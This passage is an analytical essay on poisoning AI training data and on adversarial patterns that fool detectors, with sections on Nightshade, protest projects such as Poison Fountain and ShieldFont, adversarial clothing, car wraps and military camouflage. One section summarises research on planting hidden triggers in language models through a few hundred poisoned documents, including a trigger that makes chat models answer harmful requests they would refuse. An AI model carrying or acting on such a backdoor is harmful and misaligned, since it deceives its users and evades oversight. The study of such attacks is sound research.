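That model's training data had about 2,260 clean pictures related to each concept, so roughly 45 poisoned ones would be enough. The table applies the same rule to a model trained from scratch on all 600 million pictures in LAION-Aesthetic, using the study's counts of pictures related to each concept.

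| Concept | Share of the collection | Related clean pictures | Poisoned pictures needed at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 0.012% | 72,000 | 1,440 |
| Anime | 0.036% | 216,000 | 4,320 |
| Dragon | 0.104% | 624,000 | 12,480 |
| Face | 0.85% | 5.1 million | 102,000 |
| Portrait | 3.28% | 19.7 million | about 394,000 |

A few thousand illustrators could produce 12,480 altered pictures of dragons. If scrapers collected only one in ten, the group would have to post almost 125,000. The rule may also fail at the scale of 600 million pictures, since the researchers measured it on a small model and nobody has tested it on that many.

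The updated models had already been trained on an average of 986,000 clean pictures related to each concept, and 2% of that would be nearly 20,000, yet about 100 poisoned pictures were enough. The number of clean pictures of the concept in the current round of training seems to matter most. If "dog" is as common in the 100,000 new pictures as in LAION-Aesthetic, only about 100 of their captions mention it, so 100 poisoned pictures would make up half of the new "dog" pictures. The figure of 100 therefore applies to a small update. A company that added 100 million pictures at once would dilute the poison a thousandfold.

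A little clean data doesn't repair a poisoned model. After poisoning Stable Diffusion 2 with 500 pictures, the researchers trained it on 200,000 clean ones, and the attack still succeeded 84% of the time. A company's simplest remedy would be to go back to an earlier version of the model.

### A hidden trigger in a language model

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to contradict this rule. In this October 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters write gibberish in response to a trigger phrase, although the larger models trained on far more clean text. Each poisoned document combined the opening of an ordinary text, the trigger phrase and random gibberish.

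The difference probably depends on whether the clean data contradicts the poison. Every ordinary dog photo counteracts the false link Nightshade creates between "dog" and cats. If a trigger phrase appears only in poisoned text, adding more ordinary text doesn't correct what the model learned, because none of it contains the phrase.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other hidden behaviours. They trained an existing model to switch from English to German in response to a trigger, and two chat models to answer harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. In one of the chat models, increasing the harmless training examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

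A planted trigger is a serious security problem, but it doesn't damage the model's general performance. In these tests, the models worked normally without the trigger phrase, and the poisoned chat model did about as well on standard benchmarks as one trained without poison. A trigger therefore doesn't help someone who wants to make a chatbot useless, because its users never encounter the flaw.

In the study, further training on clean text slowly weakened the trigger, and the researchers didn't test whether it would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. They also left filtering to future work, although a company that checks its text for quality might well throw out documents that end in gibberish.

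### The poisoning movement of 2026

The study nevertheless inspired a protest project, Poison Fountain, which feeds faulty computer code to crawlers, according to *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, an extract from a report by the technology site The Register. The extract describes the study as showing that a few malicious documents can "degrade model quality". The study's actual finding was narrower and depended on a trigger phrase, which scattered, ordinary programming errors lack.

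General damage would probably take far more than 250 documents. If it required the same 5% share of poison that spoiled the small image generator, damaging the 13-billion-parameter model would take nearly 8 million documents of the length used in the study. This comparison is rough because nobody knows the real share for language models. But Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that altering 6.5% of Wikipedia's text would affect only about 0.27% of a typical training collection.

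Poison Fountain's organisers think regulation has come too late because AI is already available everywhere. "What's left is weapons," one of them told The Register. According to Futurism, the same anonymous person said members of the project work for major US AI companies. If so, they may know how their employers filter data, but they have published no evidence that the faulty code has got into a model.

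Other groups spread false claims. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reported that a Reddit group called r/poison, which began in January, had 46,000 followers by August. The group's best-known success was an AI summary in the search engine DuckDuckGo that said Donald Trump had died of rabies. As with the hot-dog hoax that Schneier described, the system had most likely found the claim by searching the web. Such an answer can disappear as soon as the search finds better pages, because the model's weights have not changed.

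### ShieldFont and poisoned text

Writers can't hide a perturbation in a sentence as easily as an illustrator can hide one in brushwork, because readers can see even a one-letter change. ShieldFont, a free web font by a Brazilian design studio and the Danish type foundry Playtype, avoids this problem by giving people and scrapers different words. A web page's code might contain "The knight rode his engine into battle". The font's rules replace certain words as the browser draws them, so a visitor sees "horse" instead of "engine". Most scrapers read only the code, so they collect "engine".

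Fstoppers' *A New Font Reads Normally to You but Feeds AI Scrapers Nonsense* reports that the font replaces about a quarter of the content words and is designed to keep each sentence grammatical. Creative Bloq's *Type designers have created a free font that "poisons" AI* reports that in the makers' own tests, 55.8% of passages no longer made the same factual claim as the original, and some altered text got past public filtering software. The makers are more careful than some headline writers, and wrote on the project's code page, "We do not claim it damages the model that trains on it." They want to make scraping without permission expensive.

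How expensive scraping becomes depends on whether scrapers adapt. A company can screenshot the page and use text recognition to recover the real words. In *ShieldFont*, Posch (2026) thinks this would make scraping significantly more expensive. Someone targeting a particular site could also download the font, which contains the list of swaps. The font's makers tried this on their own file and recovered every pair of words.

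Site owners who use ShieldFont can create a private list of word swaps, which makes the text harder to decode in bulk but probably also weakens the poison. If one site turns "horse" into "engine" and another turns it into "ladder", the errors don't reinforce one another as Nightshade's do. The training data would also still contain millions of other pages that use "horse" correctly. ShieldFont is therefore better at withholding a text than at teaching a model something false.

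The same goes for Sans AI, which an advertising agency, RMIT University and the Australian Writers' Guild launched around the start of December 2026, according to *Sans AI is a font readable by humans but not by AI* (Bledsoe, 2026). The programmer Tom MacWright tried it and found that its website version replaces letters with arbitrary codes that only an attached font can display. A scraper collects what look like empty boxes, which a filter can easily discard. In *Sans AI* (2026), MacWright called the tool "mostly marketing bluster" and pointed out that it leaves blind readers without a usable text. ShieldFont has a similar problem because screen readers take their words from the code. It offers a button that reveals the original, but Fstoppers describes this as an unfinished feature that doesn't fully meet accessibility standards. One of Posch's readers, who sets a fixed font because of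 poor eyesight, complained of seeing only the false words, with no explanation.

### Filtering, duplicates and chosen data

Poison has no effect if a company removes it before training. Shan and colleagues tested several defences against Nightshade and found them all weak. Discarding pictures that were unusually hard for a clean model to learn removed 10% of the clean pictures but left an average of 159 out of 300 poisoned ones, still enough for the attack to work. Checking captions against pictures, which had worked well on mislabelled cats, caught only 47% of the poisoned pictures. Replacing the captions with machine-written ones reduced the attack's success by less than six percentage points.

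The last two defences both failed because the software that compares or writes captions uses different features from the image generator, and in those features the altered dog still looks like a dog. Captioning software therefore writes "dog" again, and the poisoned image keeps the label that the attack depends on.

But these were general methods that didn't use examples of Nightshade's output. The researchers left a filter designed for Nightshade to future work, and the removal method LightShed later recognised almost all Nightshade pictures. A company also doesn't need to catch every poisoned picture. If 12,480 poisoned pictures of dragons would be just enough to damage a model and a filter finds 99% of them, about 125 get through, and the protesters would have to post 100 times as many to make up for it.

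Deduplication, the removal of copies and near-copies, takes fewer resources but is less useful. It may reduce 500 reposts of one poisoned drawing to a single copy, but it would leave 500 different poisoned drawings in place. Poison Fountain promises a practically endless stream of new material, presumably to avoid this kind of cleaning. However, its material is computer code, which is easier to check in other ways because a company can run it. Running the code catches crashes and failed tests, but not every error of logic.

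Companies can also rely less on the open web. Pictures licensed from their makers are unlikely to contain poison, since the makers have agreed to the use. Synthetic data, which one model produces to train another, passes on an error from scraped data only if the first model learned it. In a Hacker News discussion titled *Poison Fountain*, an anonymous commenter objected that many recent gains come from reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores, and that poisoned web pages don't affect this process. An anonymous comment is weak evidence, but the point is reasonable for tasks such as programming, where tests supply the score. It applies less to a model's general knowledge, which still comes mostly from text that people wrote.

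Protesters can still hope to hurt companies that filter badly, such as small firms that update an open image model on whatever they can scrape. Training of this kind also most closely matches the conditions in which Nightshade worked best. The largest developers seem harder to hurt, because they have had Nightshade's published description since 2023 and can run the program themselves.

### Whether any model in use has suffered

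No publicly known case of protest poisoning has damaged a commercial model. Nightshade's results come from models that its makers poisoned themselves, and Souly and colleagues also trained the models they poisoned. Neither Poison Fountain nor ShieldFont has produced a damaged model.

The lack of public reports of damage is only moderate evidence that none has happened. A company whose test model drew cats when asked for dogs would probably go back to an older version and tell nobody. Small effects would also be hard to notice, since image generators drew extra legs and wrong objects long before anyone poisoned them. But a large, lasting failure in a popular model would be difficult to hide, because users would see it and the artists who had chosen the false concept would have good reason to point it out.

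### Poisoning as civil disobedience

Some supporters defend poisoning as civil disobedience, an argument that doesn't depend entirely on whether it damages models. The Polish essay *AI poisoning* (Wilkowski, 2026) describes an article in The Conversation that compares poisoning to Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her bus seat to a white passenger in 1955. The article places poisoning in a tradition of strikes, boycotts and campaigns to change the law, and cites an estimate that generative AI threatens almost 2.5 million jobs in Britain.

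Wilkowski doubts that current poisoning methods make AI useless for any important purpose, which an effective attack would have to do. Each artist has to know about the tools and use them, and companies update their systems in response. AI products therefore keep improving, and that improvement threatens creative workers.

That is a good objection to poisoning as sabotage, but civil disobedience usually works by persuading people. Parks didn't stop the buses by staying in her seat, but her arrest made the injustice of the law visible and helped to start a boycott. A different weakness in the comparison is that civil disobedience usually means breaking the law openly and being prepared to face the consequences. Parks acted in public under her own name, whereas poison works best when nobody notices it, and Poison Fountain's spokesperson is anonymous.

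An artist who posts altered versions of her own drawings may not be breaking any law. Her action is closer to a boycott, since she is declining to supply useful training data. Her case would be stronger if she were open about the alterations. ShieldFont's makers come close to this openness when they say they oppose only the idea that "publishing is the same as consenting". *Discourse Poison Fountain*, an add-on for internet forums that serves Poison Fountain's material, does too. By default it lists the poisoned pages in robots.txt, so crawlers that obey the file never collect them. The poison then reaches only companies that have ignored a clear request, though it may also reach their users, who had no part in ignoring it.

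### What would count as proof

A strange picture alone would not prove that poisoning had damaged a model. Nightshade leaves a recognisable pattern in which the model's pictures of the poisoned concept drift towards one other concept, its pictures of closely related concepts drift less, and its pictures of distant concepts stay the same. A developer could confirm the cause by removing the poisoned pictures from the training data, retraining the same model and checking whether the fault disappeared. Retraining a large model would be expensive, but a firm could run this test on a small update.

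Outsiders could run a weaker test. Suppose a group draws up 40 pairs of concepts, picks 20 at random, posts poison for those alone and keeps the list sealed until a company releases its next model. The new model then confuses six of the pairs, and all six are among the poisoned 20. If the poison had done nothing, the chance of this would be

$$\binom{20}{6}\Big/\binom{40}{6}\approx 0.01 .$$

The group would have good evidence that its pictures had changed the model. Targeting obscure concepts would limit the harm to other users and require fewer pictures, but success with a deep-sea fish wouldn't show that anyone could poison a common concept like "dog".

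Poisoned works could deter companies from using them even if they never damaged a model, but showing this would require evidence about companies' decisions. The best evidence would be internal documents, perhaps from a lawsuit, in which a developer gave the risk of poison as its reason for buying licences or not scraping a site. It would also help to know whether companies discard the Nightshade pictures they detect or clean them and train on them.

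Website owners could test whether poison deters crawlers from ignoring robots.txt. Among forums willing to use the Discourse add-on, they could install it on a random half, list similar but harmless pages in robots.txt on the rest, and count how often crawlers ignored the file on each forum. If violations fell only where the forbidden pages were poisoned, the poison would be the likely reason.

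## Clothing and car patterns against surveillance cameras

A poisoned picture may take months to affect a model, if it ever does, but a patterned shirt has to make a camera's software fail within seconds. The wearer can replace a pattern that has stopped working. But the pattern has to work as the camera records it, which is often small, creased and badly lit.

### How a detector finds people and cars

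The target is usually an object detector, a network that draws boxes around the things in a picture and names them. YOLO, a family of open-source detectors, proposes many overlapping boxes in a single pass. For each box $b$ it estimates the probability that the box contains any object at all, and the probability that such an object is a person. The score for "person" is the product of the two:

$$s_b=\Pr(\text{object in }b)\times\Pr(\text{person}\mid\text{object in }b).$$

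The detector outputs the boxes that score above a threshold, after discarding any that mostly overlap a higher-scoring one. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first pick out areas that probably contain an object, then classify each area.

Suppose a detector draws three overlapping boxes around a man, with "person" scores of 0.86, 0.80 and 0.71, and the threshold is 0.5. Lowering only the first score to 0.3 would not hide him, because the detector would report the second box instead. The pattern has to bring all three scores below 0.5. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, therefore minimised the highest "person" score among all the boxes.

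A shirt can affect the detector's score because it fills much of the box around the person. Detectors learn "what humans statistically look like in millions of training images", as the artist Simon Weckert put it in Dezeen's *Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance*. The features they learn include edges, textures and larger shapes, such as a head above shoulders. A big, strongly coloured pattern adds features that pictures of people rarely contain, and these can outweigh the evidence from the head and legs. A car wrap is meant to lower the score for "vehicle" in the same way.

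### Patterns that have to work through a lens

If a person 170 cm tall appears 60 pixels high in a street camera's picture, each pixel covers nearly 3 cm of cloth, and any finer detail in the pattern is lost. The shirt also creases as its wearer walks, the printer can't reproduce every colour on the designer's screen, and sunlight, shade and camera noise alter the colours further. Xu and colleagues tested a patch that had hidden people when they held it on stiff cardboard. Printed on a T-shirt, it worked only 18% of the time on a moving person.

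Designers deal with this by computing one pattern for many simulated views at once. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced the method and called it Expectation Over Transformation. Xu and colleagues' version for clothing, lightly adapted, is

$$\min_{\delta}\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\max_{b}\,s_b\big(t(x_i,\delta)\big)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(\delta).$$

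Here $\delta$ is the pattern and $x_1,\dots,x_M$ are video frames of people. Each $t$ is a random combination of conditions such as angle, brightness, blur and creases, drawn from the range $T$ that the designer expects, and $t(x_i,\delta)$ is the frame with the pattern on the shirt under those conditions. The last term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth shapes. To make the simulated creases realistic, Xu and colleagues filmed someone in a checkerboard T-shirt and measured how the squares moved.

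Athalye and colleagues tested the principle on a 3D-printed turtle. An image classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photos taken from various viewpoints, and a turtle in only two. They also found that fooling a classifier across a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger change to the object, which helps explain why these shirts are so garish. Another drawback of averaging is that a pattern can score well overall and still fail whenever its wearer turns sideways.

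### From a cardboard square to a whole outfit

Adversarial patches date from 2017. A patch changes only one area of a picture but can use any colours there, so it suits printing better than a faint change to the whole picture. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019) used a patch to hide people from the YOLOv2 object detector. The patch was 40 cm square and the person had to hold it, according to *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023). Xu and colleagues' T-shirt evaded detection 74% of the time in simulation and 57% when someone wore it. Researchers at Facebook also printed patches on T-shirts, according to *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023).

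Later designs cover most of the body. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that one set of real clothes had a 96% success rate against an ordinary Faster R-CNN and at least 64% against nine versions with added defences. *AdvTiles* (2026) reports more than 90% success from most angles, while an earlier camouflage design's success rate varied widely as the wearer turned.

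The clearest comparison of indoor and outdoor results comes from thermal cameras, which record heat instead of visible colour. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026), volunteers wore three kinds of clothing in front of a camera connected to YOLOv9. The table shows how often the detector missed them.

| Clothing | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial pattern | 80.1% | 76.9% |
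| Random pattern | 26.5% | 23.0% |
| Ordinary clothes | 7.1% | 8.4% |

The results were similar indoors and outdoors. The random pattern is the more useful comparison because it hid people about a quarter of the time without being computed for that purpose. The computed design hid them about 54 percentage points more often in both settings.

Changing the detector affects a pattern's success far more. In *VFACamou* (2026), a pattern computed on Faster R-CNN succeeded 93% of the time against that detector, 56% against YOLOv9 and 40% against the much older YOLOv3. The 2019 patch succeeded 28% to 48% of the time against YOLOv8, depending on the test, and about 0.1% against YOLOv9.

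These studies usually measure success as the share of video frames in which the detector misses the wearer. A person walking down a street appears in many frames, so the risk builds up as it does for someone with many cloaked photos. At Zhang and colleagues' 96% success rate, the chance of escaping detection in all of 30 independent frames would be only about 30%. In practice, failures probably cluster, for instance when the wearer turns, so the true chance should be higher. An operator who waits for several detections in a row to avoid false alarms would also miss more people.

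Evidence on cars is more limited. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used printed patterns on 1:24-scale model cars for its "real-world" tests, so the tests did not account for engine heat or a driver's need to see out. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) aims to make the pattern look natural to people, but generates it by editing 2D images, without modelling the car's shape or materials.

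### Simon Weckert's shirt

Weckert made Digital Camouflage, a button-down shirt with blurry blobs of green and pink, in response to new police cameras at Kottbusser Tor in Berlin. Koebler (2026) reports in *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras* that the cameras are the city's first police-run cameras with object recognition. Weckert worries that software that flags people lying on the ground will send police to the homeless.

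The shirt targets the YOLO detector. Weckert trained the pattern with open-source software from earlier research, repeatedly showing a candidate to the detector, measuring the "person" score and adjusting the design. Koebler stood in front of a camera running a detector, which drew a green box labelled "PERSON" on a screen. Holding up the shirt made the box disappear, and pulling it away brought the box back.

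That is good evidence that the shirt can affect this detector at close range. But holding up any shirt hides part of the body, so repeating the demonstration with a plain shirt would show how much the pattern contributes. The demonstration is also little evidence of how the shirt would perform at Kottbusser Tor. In *Digital Camouflage* (2026), Weckert writes that the authorities are keeping the manufacturer secret and that no outsider can check how a government system would react. The demonstrations use a generic detector, and results depend on the model, distance, angle and light. Dezeen's report introduced the shirt as one that AI video systems cannot detect, but Weckert calls it "not a promise of anonymity" and thinks of it partly as a visible objection to being watched.

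### Bill Swearingen's patterns and the wrapped Yaris

Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity specialist in Kansas City, started noRecognition after he considered going to a protest and wondered who might keep a list of those present. The project makes patterns for clothing and, more recently, for cars. Swearingen said in a June interview, *No Recognition* (Wilmore, 2026), that most of the testing was still in simulation. By August the project had run 31.7 million digital tests, according to Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* Swearingen called beating a single model "a solved problem" and said he was now looking for one pattern that works on many.

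Swearingen's patterns worked against 11 open-source algorithms. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* infers from this that they can also fool Flock's number-plate cameras, Axon's police body cameras and devices running Clearview's face recognition, but that doesn't follow. Price's *Black Hat Talks I'm Excited to Attend This Year (Kymberlee's version)* claims only that some of the tested models share an architecture with those in commercial products. Models with the same architecture can have different weights, so a pattern that fools one may not fool another.

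*DarkCogswell* (2026), a post on the blog hamradio.my, describes a more relevant, simulated test from the project's research page. Swearingen took a detector from a commercial camera's software, and clothing that covered the whole body escaped it in 148 of 240 trials (61.7%). As a sensible control, the project also tests a plain black garment of the same size and subtracts its score. However, the figure is second-hand and doesn't measure how well printed cloth works.

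The best public evidence comes from a test in which Swearingen and Donut Media, a motoring channel, wrapped a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of the patterns and drove it past a Flock camera. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen said in August, as TechSpot reported. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026), which describes the video of the test, gives a more modest account. Without the wrap, the camera's software detected a vehicle with over 90% confidence. According to Swearingen, the camera saves no photo if confidence is below 75%.

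The camera still detected the car when the team wrapped only the body, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. Carscoops attributes this to the camera's use of other details, including the wheels and the car's heat. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which made the car unsafe to drive. Carscoops doesn't mention a test with a plain wrap over the same windows, so the covering alone might explain some of the result.

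People are buying adversarial clothing without waiting for better evidence that it works. Swearingen's crowdfunding campaign asked for $5,000 and had raised more than $130,000 by the end of August, according to Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?* Bruce Schneier calls such clothing "mostly security theater". In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, Schneier (2026) sees no reason to trust it without serious testing, and points out that even a garment that passes a test may fail against the next version of the software. The founder of Cap_able, an Italian maker of patterned knitwear, acknowledged to The New York Sun that its clothes cannot stay protective forever (*The Ugly Sweaters That Make You Invisible to Face Recognition Technology*).

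### What the pattern doesn't cover

Swearingen acknowledges the main limit: "You're still on video; you're still recorded." The patterns are meant to keep software from logging that a particular person walked by at eleven. This could help someone nobody is looking for a good deal, because hardly anyone has time to watch most surveillance footage, but it helps much less if the police already want to find that person.

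A shirt that hides a body from a person detector also leaves the face bare. If a system looks for faces only inside the boxes it has labelled "person", a missed body may mean a missed face. A system that searches the whole picture for faces loses nothing. Phones report their location whatever their owners wear, and a plate reader that looks for the plate itself doesn't need to recognise the car. (Stickers on the plate, which also appear in Donut Media's video, are less conspicuous but may be illegal.)

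A person's posture and movement can also reveal them. For Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*, a reviewer walked past a consumer security camera wearing products from several brands. All the garments from two of the brands prevented the camera's "human detected" alert. But a program that estimates limb positions still detected the reviewer, and those positions could be used to help recognise someone by their walk. Other cameras record both visible light and heat. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) reports evading several detectors that combine the two in 116 videos, but only with clothes made to alter both kinds of image.

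People notice these patterns too, and Carscoops thought the wrapped Yaris would be easy to pick out of a line-up of a million cars. *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates* (Schneier, 2026) describes how software can also use distinctive features. Flock lets police search for vehicles by their decals, bumper stickers and roof racks when they don't have a full plate number. If a vivid wrap fails at one camera in ten, investigators can use the photo from that camera to look for the wrap in everyone else's footage.

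Swearingen's clothing has a version of the same problem. Each piece in the first run carries a pattern generated for one person, and the strongest patterns stay off the internet so that camera operators can't train on them. A unique pattern is harder to train against, but it also singles out its wearer, and the seller may know who bought it. If hundreds of protesters wore the same pattern, it wouldn't identify any of them, but the operator would quickly have plenty of pictures to train on. Swearingen hopes eventually to make a scarf that nobody would recognise as anti-surveillance clothing, which would remove the dilemma, but the need to work at many distances and angles tends to make designs more recognisable.

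### A field test

Research on disguises against face recognition has found the same gap between laboratory and real-world results. Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026), in *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, tested disguises in real life and concluded that digital attacks work well but do not capture the complexity of live systems. A convincing trial of clothing would use the cameras and software that an operator runs. Volunteers of different builds would walk past the cameras by day and by night, wearing three outfits in random order: the adversarial one, a plain one of the same cut, and one with an equally bright but unoptimised pattern. Cars would need the same comparisons, with their windows clear.

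Testers should count how often the system logs each person or car during a whole pass, instead of counting frames. They would need many passes. If the camera logged none of 60 passes, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. At that rate, a commuter who passed it twice each working day might appear in its records twice a month.

A second measurement should cover the danger of standing out. Investigators would have a fixed amount of time to trace each volunteer's route using all the footage and logs. The clothes would have protected somebody if investigators traced fewer people in adversarial clothes than in plain ones, but would have done harm if they traced more, even if the pattern had evaded the detector every time.

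Flock's cameras are the easier ones to test first, because Donut Media's team has already obtained confidence readings from one. In Berlin, the police would have to cooperate, either voluntarily or because a court or regulator ordered them to. In both cases, the testers should repeat the trial after the operator has updated the software and trained it on the footage its cameras recorded in the first round.

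## Military camouflage against automatic target recognition

Armies that want to hide from cameras have the same problem as someone in a patterned shirt, but at much longer distances. Automatic target recognition is software that finds and identifies military objects in pictures from drones, aircraft or satellites. Ordinary camouflage may do little against it. The Belgian armed forces presented new camouflage clothing in April 2022. *AI – Resistant Camouflage*, from the Royal Military Academy of Belgium, reports that a YOLO detector found the soldiers and the defence minister in a photo of the event with similar confidence. The soldiers were presumably posing, so the photo is weak evidence of how the clothing works in a wood. The academy has a project running until 2027 to design patterns against such detectors, beginning with stationary targets.

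An army that knows a recognition model can compute a pattern to fool it, much as designers of adversarial clothing do. In *Adversarial camouflage for naval vessels*, Aurdal, Løkken and colleagues (2019) trained one network to tell military ships from civilian ones and another to generate patterns that confused the first. The patterns worked very well, but they only had to fool the network they were made for.

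Alternatively, an army can make a target look unlike anything in the images the enemy's model was trained on. This takes only paint and no knowledge of the model. Training adjusts a model's output for its training images and similar ones, so its output for a very strange-looking truck is unpredictable. The model may still classify it as a truck, and the army has no way to check in advance.

### Striped trucks and tyres on bombers

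In late May 2026, photos began to appear online showing Russian military trucks with white patterns over their dark paint. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two designs, zebra stripes and leaf-like swirls, both of which also cover the wheels. The patterns resemble the "dazzle" paint that the British navy put on ships from 1917 to make their range and course harder to judge through a periscope.

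At the time, Ukraine was attacking supply trucks up to 200 km behind the front. A Russian military blogger wrote that the paint was meant to confuse the Hornet, a US-made attack drone. An operator picks a target, which the drone's AI may have flagged, and the drone then uses AI to fly the last part of the attack itself. According to RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, the Hornet is made of polystyrene and reportedly costs $6,000.

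Experts thought the paint could work. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy told RFE/RL that patterns missing from the drone's training data would certainly affect its detector. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, thought the tactic might be more effective than many people realise, though any one paint job would work only briefly. But in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), which France 24 first published, the Russian blogger called an effect on modern drones unlikely and said the paint could only be judged in combat.

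In UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026), Ukrainian drone commander Mykola Kolesnyk promised to hit "these zebras, ostriches, rhinos". He gave no figures, and he would be unlikely to say so if the paint were working. Nobody has published a comparison of how often drones miss striped and plain trucks. Even loss rates would be hard to interpret, because Russia may paint the trucks that use the most dangerous roads.

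Russia began laying tyres on the wings of its bombers in 2023. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* presents remarks made in September 2024 by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, as confirmation of the tyres' purpose. Moore said that with tyres on top of the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". Moore's remark is about vision models, and doesn't establish what Russia intended or that the tyres ever saved an aircraft.

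Some of the missiles Ukraine was using at the time have seekers that form an image from heat. Unlike paint, a layer of tyres might also break up an aircraft's outline in that image. SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?* notes that the tyres didn't help during Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine's 2025 drone attack on Russian air bases, but attributes this to how Ukraine carried out the attack.

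### RAND's Jeep in the desert

The most thorough public study of whether computed patterns would work in war is *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, published in December 2022 by RAND, a US research organisation. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues imagined US forces looking for a valuable enemy object with cameras, radar and intercepted communications. People have time for only a small part of the data, so software sifts it and people check what the software finds. The researchers assumed that the enemy, who wants the software to miss the object, couldn't break into US computers and had to alter the object itself.

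The first test measured how much an attacker needs to know about a classifier to fool it. On a set of tiny images, a simple classifier was right 73% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 8% when the attacker had an exact copy of it, and to 18% when the attacker knew neither its design nor its training data. Keeping the classifier secret therefore helped only a little in this test, but the attacker could digitally change every pixel, which is not possible with a real truck.

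For a more realistic test, they fixed printed patches to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. In an earlier digital test, the patches had reduced detection to nearly zero on all three models. The printed patches had some effect at about 100 feet, where the models detected the Jeep as two separate objects. Higher up, the camera could not resolve the pattern, and the patches stopped working. The researchers had full knowledge of the models, which favoured the attacker. But the models had no category for Jeeps, and two were not designed for desert scenes, so the test was not a reliable measure of how a purpose-built military detector would perform.

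The width a patch needs is proportional to its distance from the camera. If a patch one metre wide works from 100 feet, it would have to be 250 metres wide to look the same size to the same camera from 25,000 feet. A longer lens reduces the width needed, but the side using the patch doesn't choose the lens. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a patch might have to be at least as big as a football field, which is too big for anything that moves.

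They also calculated what a nearly perfect pattern would achieve. If it fooled the detector in 99% of frames and the failures didn't cluster, a camera recording 30 frames a second would still see the vehicle on average once every

$$\frac{1}{30\times 0.01}\approx 3.3\ \text{seconds},$$

which is often enough to follow it.

Cruder methods sometimes did better. In a test on voice recordings, software identified the speaker 82% of the time. Adding a computed disturbance lowered this to 70%, while reducing the recording's sampling rate lowered it to 32%. The study concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, because they require a lot of knowledge and simpler methods often work better.

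That conclusion applies less directly to the striped trucks. Stripes as long as a truck are visible from much farther away than the detail in a patch, and cheap attack drones get closer to their targets than high-flying surveillance aircraft do. White paint is also one of the cheap methods.

### Hiding from people as well

Like the wrapped Yaris, striped trucks are easy for people to spot. Newdick points out that the stripes make sense only where Ukrainians are unlikely to see them, even through a drone's camera. In-Q-Tel's *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage* tested patches against detectors that search overhead images, and found the patches so easy to detect that it questioned whether they count as camouflage.

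Restricting a pattern to ordinary military colours usually makes it less effective. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) found that textures someone could realistically apply to a vehicle worked less well than unrestricted ones, which worked very well. Changing the vehicle's shape too made up most of the difference. Defence researchers have also designed patterns for vehicles and command tents in colours close to those of NATO camouflage nets. Some of these patterns make a detector report many false objects instead of hiding the real one. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020) notes that aircraft and ships are hard to cover with nets, which leaves fewer options for camouflaging them.

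The most detailed recent figures are for soldiers' clothing. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, builds a pattern from 256 points, each with a fixed colour from a camouflage palette. The colour at position $p$ is

$$f(p)=\sum_{i=1}^{256} w_i(p)\,c_i,\qquad w_i(p)=\frac{e^{-\|p-s_i\|/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{-\|p-s_k\|/\tau}},$$

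where $s_i$ is the location of point $i$ and $c_i$ is its colour. Because $\tau$ is very small, each spot takes almost exactly the colour of the nearest point, which produces angular patches like those on some real uniforms. The program can move the points but can't change their colours. It moves them until a detector's confidence that it sees a person is as low as possible.

The researchers put the patterns on the clothes of computer-generated people and measured average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a detector finds people and draws boxes around them. For comparison, they used random patterns in the same colours.

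| Palette | Random pattern | Optimised pattern | Random, new backgrounds | Optimised, new backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| Coastal | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| Sahara | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| Urban | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Night | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.89 | 0.38 |

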